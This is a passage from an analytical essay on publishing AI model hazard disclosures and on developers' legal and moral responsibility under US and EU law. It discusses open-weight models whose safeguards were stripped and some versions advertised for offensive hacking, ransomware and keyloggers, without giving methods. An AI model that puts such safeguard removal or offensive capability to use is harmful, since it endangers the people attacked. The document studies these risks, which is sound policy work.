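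Users seldom need the prompts or attack code used to test for a hazard. Researchers need them to repeat the test or fix the fault, but a developer can share them privately. For most hazards, a developer could therefore publish the score and test conditions and withhold the prompts and code.

Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar list for AI research, which runs from basic results through code and data to trained models and easy-to-use tools. Less skilled people can use the later items. Model weights are near the end of the list, and a score in the model card adds little to what an attacker can do compared with the weights. If the score is too dangerous to publish, the developer should probably question whether to release the weights.

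### Warnings as marketing

Some people suspect that developers warn about their models to advertise them. If so, a warning could do more harm than good by attracting attackers to a model and leading honest users to overestimate the danger.

In 2019, Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. Later, when his own team published a similar model in full, he wrote that these models did carry dangers and that this was a reason to give researchers access to them, so his new position also supported immediate release.

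Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 both advertised the model and warned about it. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes Z.ai's admission that the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks". Z.ai also published the model's high scores and launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Z.ai reported flaws in 269 software projects, including a flaw in code written four decades earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, expected the model to be "a boon for defensive security work". A claim that a model is good at finding flaws will interest security companies and criminals for the same reason.

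In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) wrote in June that Chinese open-weight laboratories had taken every opportunity for "easy marketing wins". He was discussing the timing of the earlier model's release, two months before the warning, so his remark is evidence of a general habit, not of what Z.ai intended in August. In ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said the delay was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for releasing weights late. The researcher saw this as a sign of more sophisticated risk management.

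Motives are hard to prove, and a warning that serves as an advertisement can still be true, so it is more useful to check whether the warning is accurate. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, so by this measure Z.ai had good reason for its warning.

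Anthropic has a commercial interest in this question because it sells access to closed models, and Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes the large commercial stakes in the debate over open models. Both companies benefit from the belief that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, Z.ai because it makes its model look powerful and Anthropic because it makes open-weight models look dangerous. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence. CAISI's assessment carries more weight because CAISI has no model to sell, although it is an American agency assessing a Chinese company.

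*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants. It cites a joint test of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, by the American and British AI safety institutes. On 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. But in Z.ai's own tests on the same benchmark, ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, so Kimi K3's reassuring result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

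### Stripped models and evidence of misuse

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards, Stokel-Walker reported in November. Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3 came a month after that count, so it can't have contributed to it. The count is evidence that many people remove safeguards and share the results, but not that they chose the models by reading hazard disclosures.

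A stripped model is not evidence of an attack either. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says that most of the demand is for legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Weidmann is not a disinterested source, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who called such models a "natural magnet for the bad guys", agreed that they also help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the benefits did not outweigh the risks.

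Versions of GLM-5.3 appeared soon after its release, and some look much more worrying. In early October, Hugging Face removed one whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same developer still offered another version and claimed that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. A different developer described its version as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested its ability to write ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a person types).

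A low refusal rate is a selling point in the model cards of unrestricted models, though it would be a warning in Z.ai's. An attacker who wants an unrestricted model can search for one by its label, and has little need to study the developer's account of the original model's weaknesses. Hugging Face's moderators can use the same labels, though the company did not explain why it had removed one openly offensive model and left others.

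Z.ai's warning may have inspired some of these versions. Their makers may also have seen the benchmark scores or read the news, or they may routinely strip every popular model. Stokel-Walker found similar versions of DeepSeek and Kimi models on offer.

The Donweb article reports Lambert's view that, as of 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Later that month, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October", Lambert asked whether he had been wrong about the risk. He saw the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. However, a disclosed vulnerability is not an attack, and people could have found those flaws with many models, including closed ones.

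As with the earlier releases, nobody seems to have traced a documented case of misuse to Z.ai's own hazard disclosure. This is only modestly reassuring, because attackers rarely explain how they chose their tools. Messages in which an attacker discusses a model card would be better evidence. It would be hard to isolate the effect of warnings by comparing models released with and without them, because developers give the strongest warnings about the most capable models, which would attract attackers anyway.

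## Whether a warning shifts responsibility

A developer that warns people about a model's hazards may still be responsible for harm the model causes. Legal liability determines who must compensate an injured person. Regulatory duties, such as publishing test results, apply even if nobody gets hurt, and a developer that meets them might still lose a lawsuit. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, whatever a court or regulator decides.

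### Product liability in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law, so the rules vary. An injured person can usually bring several claims about the same product.

| Claim | What the injured person argues | What a clear warning does |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | The maker knew or could have known of a danger and did not adequately warn about it | Often defeats the claim, if it reached the right people |
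| Design defect | The design itself was unsafe | Usually leaves the claim standing |
| Negligence | The maker acted carelessly, for example by releasing the product at all | Shows some care, but also proves that the maker knew |

A car with unreliable brakes is still unsafe if its maker puts a warning on the dashboard. Courts generally expect a maker to remove a danger when it reasonably can, even if it has warned users. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

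Someone who sued Meta over the faults it disclosed in OPT-175B could argue that Meta should have removed the Reddit text from the training data or trained the model to refuse certain requests. Meta could reply that researchers needed an unrepaired model, which is a real benefit to weigh against the risk. That reply is stronger if only researchers have the weights.

A maker must also allow for misuse it can reasonably foresee. A research-only licence is some evidence of how the developer meant people to use a model, but it doesn't help the developer much if they had good reason to expect companies to put the model into products anyway. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to identify foreseeable misuses and abuses, including help with weapons. That is sensible, but the list is also evidence of what the developer foresaw. Deliberate crimes are harder to judge, and a court may decide that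 the criminal alone caused the harm, though it is less likely to do so if the risk of that crime was the main reason to be careful.

An injured person can generally use a developer's published statements as evidence against it. Z.ai, for example, could hardly deny knowing that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. Proof that a developer knew of a hazard helps most with a negligence claim. In many states it can also support punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when the conduct was especially bad.

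Staying silent about known hazards carries legal risks for a developer, even though a cautious lawyer might advise it. Plaintiffs in a US lawsuit can demand internal documents, and a jury would probably judge a company more harshly for hiding test results than for publishing them. A silent developer would also lose its best answer to a failure-to-warn claim. Avoiding the tests doesn't solve the problem, because a maker can be liable for dangers it could have discovered.

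### Warnings to experts

The sophisticated-user defence is the legal rule that best fits a release to researchers. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), William Johnson alleged that phosgene gas from a refrigerant had damaged his lungs. The California Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the manufacturer, holding that a maker need not warn someone who already knows, or should know, about a danger. According to Goodwin's *California Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated User Defense* (2008), the defence can completely defeat claims of negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness).

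Mondaq's *California Adopts Sophisticated User Defense* explains that the law assumes an expert knows the product's dangers, so the lack of a warning isn't the legal cause of the injury. The court also worried that people would stop paying attention to warnings if makers had to warn everyone about everything.

Meta required people to apply for access to OPT-175B, and the application forms would have helped it use this defence because they were evidence of the applicants' expertise. It had no such evidence about people who downloaded the smaller models. Although the defence suits a research release well, it covers few of the likely harms, because it depends on what the injured person knew, and the people a language model injures are seldom the researchers studying it.

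A related rule covers experts who stand between the supplier and the person who gets hurt. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the California Supreme Court considered what a supplier of raw asbestos owed to people who handled other companies' finished products. According to Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast May 24, 2016* (2016), the supplier must have warned its immediate buyer, or sold to a buyer it knew was, or should have been, aware of the danger. It must also have reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on.

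The asbestos supplier failed the second part because the record did not show that it had actually and reasonably relied on another company to warn people such as William Webb, as the American Law Institute's *California Adopts Restatement’s Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* reports. A developer that posts weights for anonymous download would have the same difficulty, since it can't name the company it relied on. Evidence that people routinely drop notices when they reuse models would make its reliance look even less reasonable. A developer would have a much better argument if it vetted applicants, made them promise to pass on the card, and checked that they did.

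### Whether a model is a product

All these claims except negligence generally require a product, and US courts have only begun to decide whether AI counts as one. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging that the company's chatbot app, Character.AI, was defectively designed. The company argued that software isn't a tangible good and so can't be subject to strict liability. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

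The ruling is narrower than that title suggests, because the court treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect came from its design (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, 2025). The judge was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, not whether the app was defective. In July the court refused to let the company appeal immediately (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

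Other cases raise the same question. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places *Garcia* in a line of rulings, beginning with social media, in which courts look at how a platform works. In 2025, people filed seven lawsuits in California alleging that OpenAI caused or contributed to users' suicides. Florida's attorney general has brought the first lawsuit by a state against the company, according to Rinkerman (2026).

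AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* identifies several open disputes over chatbot liability. A court could decide that a chatbot is a service that delivers speech, which would put it outside strict product liability. Plaintiffs could struggle to prove what caused someone to act. If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, most claims over that output, including negligence, would probably fail.

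These lawsuits concern finished services that ordinary people used. Weights are less like a conventional product, because they do nothing until someone loads them into other software. A court might treat them as a component of whatever product uses them, or as published information. No US court seems to have decided which.

### The new European directive

The EU has settled more of these questions by legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and so would the original GLM-5.3 if it was on the EU market by then. A company that substantially changes an older model and sells the result in 2027 would come under the new directive.

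Each member country has to write the directive into its own law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The directive makes software a product, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it over the internet. An injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. But information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". The directive doesn't mention model weights, so a developer might argue that they are only information, while an injured person could point out that a component can be intangible.

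According to the directive's introductory text, a warning is not "sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court also considers how the maker presented the product and whom it was for. The public might reasonably expect less safety from a model that only specialists can get than from a health app. A warning can therefore help define what kind of product the developer supplied, but it can't excuse a product that is too dangerous for its foreseeable uses.

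An admission can also remove one of a developer's defences. A maker can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that published test results showing the defect can't prove that. A developer's own ignorance isn't enough either, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone.

Under the directive, a contract term could not limit what a company owes someone its product has hurt either. That includes a clause like Meta's, which supplied OPT "with all faults". Meta's clause requiring users to cover its losses is different, because the directive does not forbid companies to divide the cost among themselves afterwards. Other rules may limit how they do it.

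The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves. A job applicant rejected because of a model's stereotypes would have to rely on another law, even if the developer had disclosed that fault. The directive also excludes property that people use only for work, and companies can't claim under it.

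The directive is hard to apply to dangerous capabilities. A model that is very good at hacking is doing what its developer trained it to do, so a victim might struggle to show that it is defective, though they could argue that the public is entitled to expect better safeguards. If the model is defective, a criminal's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability. The victim would still have to connect the attack to that model, which is often impossible.

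The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

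#### The open-source exclusion

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading the software to a public site does not by itself count as commercial activity. Supplying it for money does, and so does supplying it in return for personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

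The directive describes free and open-source software as software that people can freely use, change and redistribute. A research-only licence doesn't allow that, so a university that chose one to prevent harm might lose an exclusion it would have had under Apache 2.0. The university could still argue that it never put the model on the market commercially. A large company would find that harder to argue, because giving a model away may bring it customers or influence and so be part of its business.

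If a business builds a product with open-source software that the directive excludes, the business can be liable for the software's defects but the original developer cannot. This is the closest the directive comes to shifting responsibility from a developer to a business that uses its software. However, the exclusion depends on how the developer supplied the software and applies whether or not the developer published a warning.

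The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament split over whether to revive it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

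### What regulators require developers to disclose

The AI Act deals mainly with what developers must do before any harm occurs. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

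A developer that publishes a model's weights, design and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, licences that allow only research or non-commercial use don't qualify for the exemption, so a research-only release can require more documentation than an unrestricted one.

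The Act separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A research-only licence helps to show that purpose, but the model must have no other. If Meta released OPT-175B today and then built a public chatbot on it, as it did with BlenderBot 3, a regulator could reasonably question whether the exemption still applied.

The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). However, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses, with new deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028.

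California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As signed in September 2025, it requires developers to publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and restrictions. The largest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false statements about it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a public download would require a report but a small release to testers might not.

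New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Most of the research releases in 2022 and 2023 were far too small for these thresholds. A common estimate of training effort is six calculations per parameter per token. For the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that gives

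6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³

which is about an eighteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Training effort is a rough guide to capability and says little about faults such as bias. A small model that someone has fine-tuned for a dangerous speciality would escape SB 53 entirely.

These laws don't compensate injured people, and complying with them doesn't make a developer immune from lawsuits. But breaking them could count against a developer in court. Under the EU directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It is an open question whether failing to provide a document required by the AI Act would count as such a breach.

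### A patient, two companies and a missing card

An invented case shows how these rules might work together. A large company releases a language model for anyone to download under a research-only licence. In the model card, the company reports that the model gave unsafe answers to 40 of 500 questions about combining medicines, and advises against medical use. A second firm fine-tunes the model to sound more reassuring and deletes the card. It sells the result in 2027 as a health app in California and Germany. A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the app whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. It tells her she can, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

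**The second firm** is in the weakest position. In California, the woman could claim that it failed to warn her, designed the app badly and acted carelessly. The firm read the card and then deleted it, which gives her lawyer evidence that the firm knew about the danger and concealed it. Its best argument is that the app provides a service or protected speech. The reasoning in *Garcia* doesn't settle this, because bad medical advice can be both a result of the app's design and something the app expresses.

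In Germany, the firm would count as the manufacturer. It could not avoid liability by blaming the developer, because two companies responsible for the same damage can each owe the injured person the full amount. It might argue, as a defence available to those who modify products, that the fault lay in a part it hadn't changed. But fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, so an unchanged part would be hard to identify. Selling the whole app as its own could also weaken the firm's defence.

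**The developer** has a better case but could still lose. It warned everyone who looked at the card and prohibited commercial use. In California, though, under *Webb*, it would have to show that it reasonably relied on the second firm to pass on the warning, and it didn't know the firm existed. If the firm had applied for the weights and promised to keep the card, the developer could point to that promise.

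The claim over the model's design would remain. Midpage's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc*, a summary of the asbestos case, mentions a rule that limits a component supplier's liability for the design of the finished product. The rule mainly protects suppliers of sound components, and this model gave unsafe answers before anyone fine-tuned it. The developer's best reply is that the second firm's concealment was the real cause of the injury. A court might well agree, but no court seems to have ruled on comparable facts.

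In Germany, a court would have to settle whether weights are software, whether the company released them as part of a commercial activity, and whether a model meant for researchers is defective because it fails at a task its developer advised against. The woman has a claim against the developer under the directive only if the court answers yes to all three, in which case the second firm's misconduct does not reduce what the developer owes her. If a non-profit group had released the same weights under Apache 2.0 without any commercial activity, only the second firm would be liable under the directive, and the woman might get nothing if it went bankrupt.

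**The hosting site** is less exposed to liability. The directive's rule for online platforms covers sites where consumers buy from traders. Such a site is liable only if it appears to be the seller, or to control the seller, and also fails to identify a responsible company in time. A site that offers free weights under the developer's name is unlikely to meet those conditions.

The patient never saw the developer's card, so nobody can fairly hold it against her. If the app had clearly told her to check with a pharmacist and she ignored the advice, a court could reduce her compensation. A line about "informational purposes" at the bottom of a screen should count for much less, because the firm had trained its app to reassure people.

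### Who deserves the blame

*Informed experts accept the risk.* Adults are entitled to take risks they understand, and researchers often work with dangerous things on purpose. If the developer has explained the fault precisely, the researcher may know better than the developer how to handle it. Blaming the developer for what follows would treat the researcher as incapable of deciding, and would encourage developers to keep faulty models away from the people best able to repair them.

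The argument that a warning shifts responsibility is convincing when the researcher is the one who might get hurt. The warning must be specific enough for the researcher to know what they are accepting, and it must reach everyone who works with the weights, including colleagues who never applied for them. But nobody can consent on another person's behalf. A researcher who builds a public chatbot takes on new duties to its users, who haven't agreed to the risks.

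*A developer that knowingly makes an irrevocable release keeps a share of the blame.* Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights. The decision to publish is therefore their last reliable chance to prevent misuse, and when they make it they know more about the model than anyone else. Barrett and colleagues propose that an organisation should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has much more information or ability than others in the chain. Before release, that organisation is nearly always the developer. One party's blame also doesn't remove another's. The second firm in the medical case can be fully to blame for deleting the card while the developer is partly to blame for giving it the model.

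A defender of open release can object that this penalizes honesty, since a developer that looked for faults and published them would seem guiltier than one that never looked. But developers also have a duty to look, so one that carelessly failed to do so deserves blame too. The objection is still a reason to make the developer's share of the blame depend on how serious and likely the harm was, how much good the release did, and whether a safer option, such as an API, would have served researchers nearly as well. Releasing a model with a known fault can be justified even if the developer keeps a share of the blame.

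On this view, a warning must first reach the people at the company who decide whether to release the model, while they can still change their minds. A model card written after that decision may help users, but it can't make the decision responsible. Chae and colleagues argue that model cards can pass on information but can't allocate responsibility between a developer and the people who build on its model.

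*People harmed downstream never saw the warning.* A patient harmed by the model didn't choose it, couldn't have known what it was and gained nothing from the research it was released for. Warning other people doesn't give her a chance to avoid the danger. If companies could discharge their duties by informing one another, everyone in the chain might be able to say that they had passed the warning on, or had expected someone else to, even though no one had told the person with the most to lose.

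One reply is that bystanders rarely see the warnings on dangerous products. Pedestrians don't read car manuals, yet few people think it wrong to sell cars. But pedestrians have other protection, because drivers need licences and usually insurance, and cars have to pass safety tests. Someone who downloads weights may face none of those checks.

To protect a patient who asks an app about her medicines, a warning would have to reach someone who could act on it at the time, such as the app's safety staff, a doctor who recommends the app, or the patient herself. A plain instruction to check with a pharmacist would help her more than a table of failure rates. Other victims couldn't protect themselves even with a perfect warning. If someone uses Stable Diffusion to put a woman's face into a sexual image, she may never have used an image generator, and reading the model card would not have let her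 prevent the picture.
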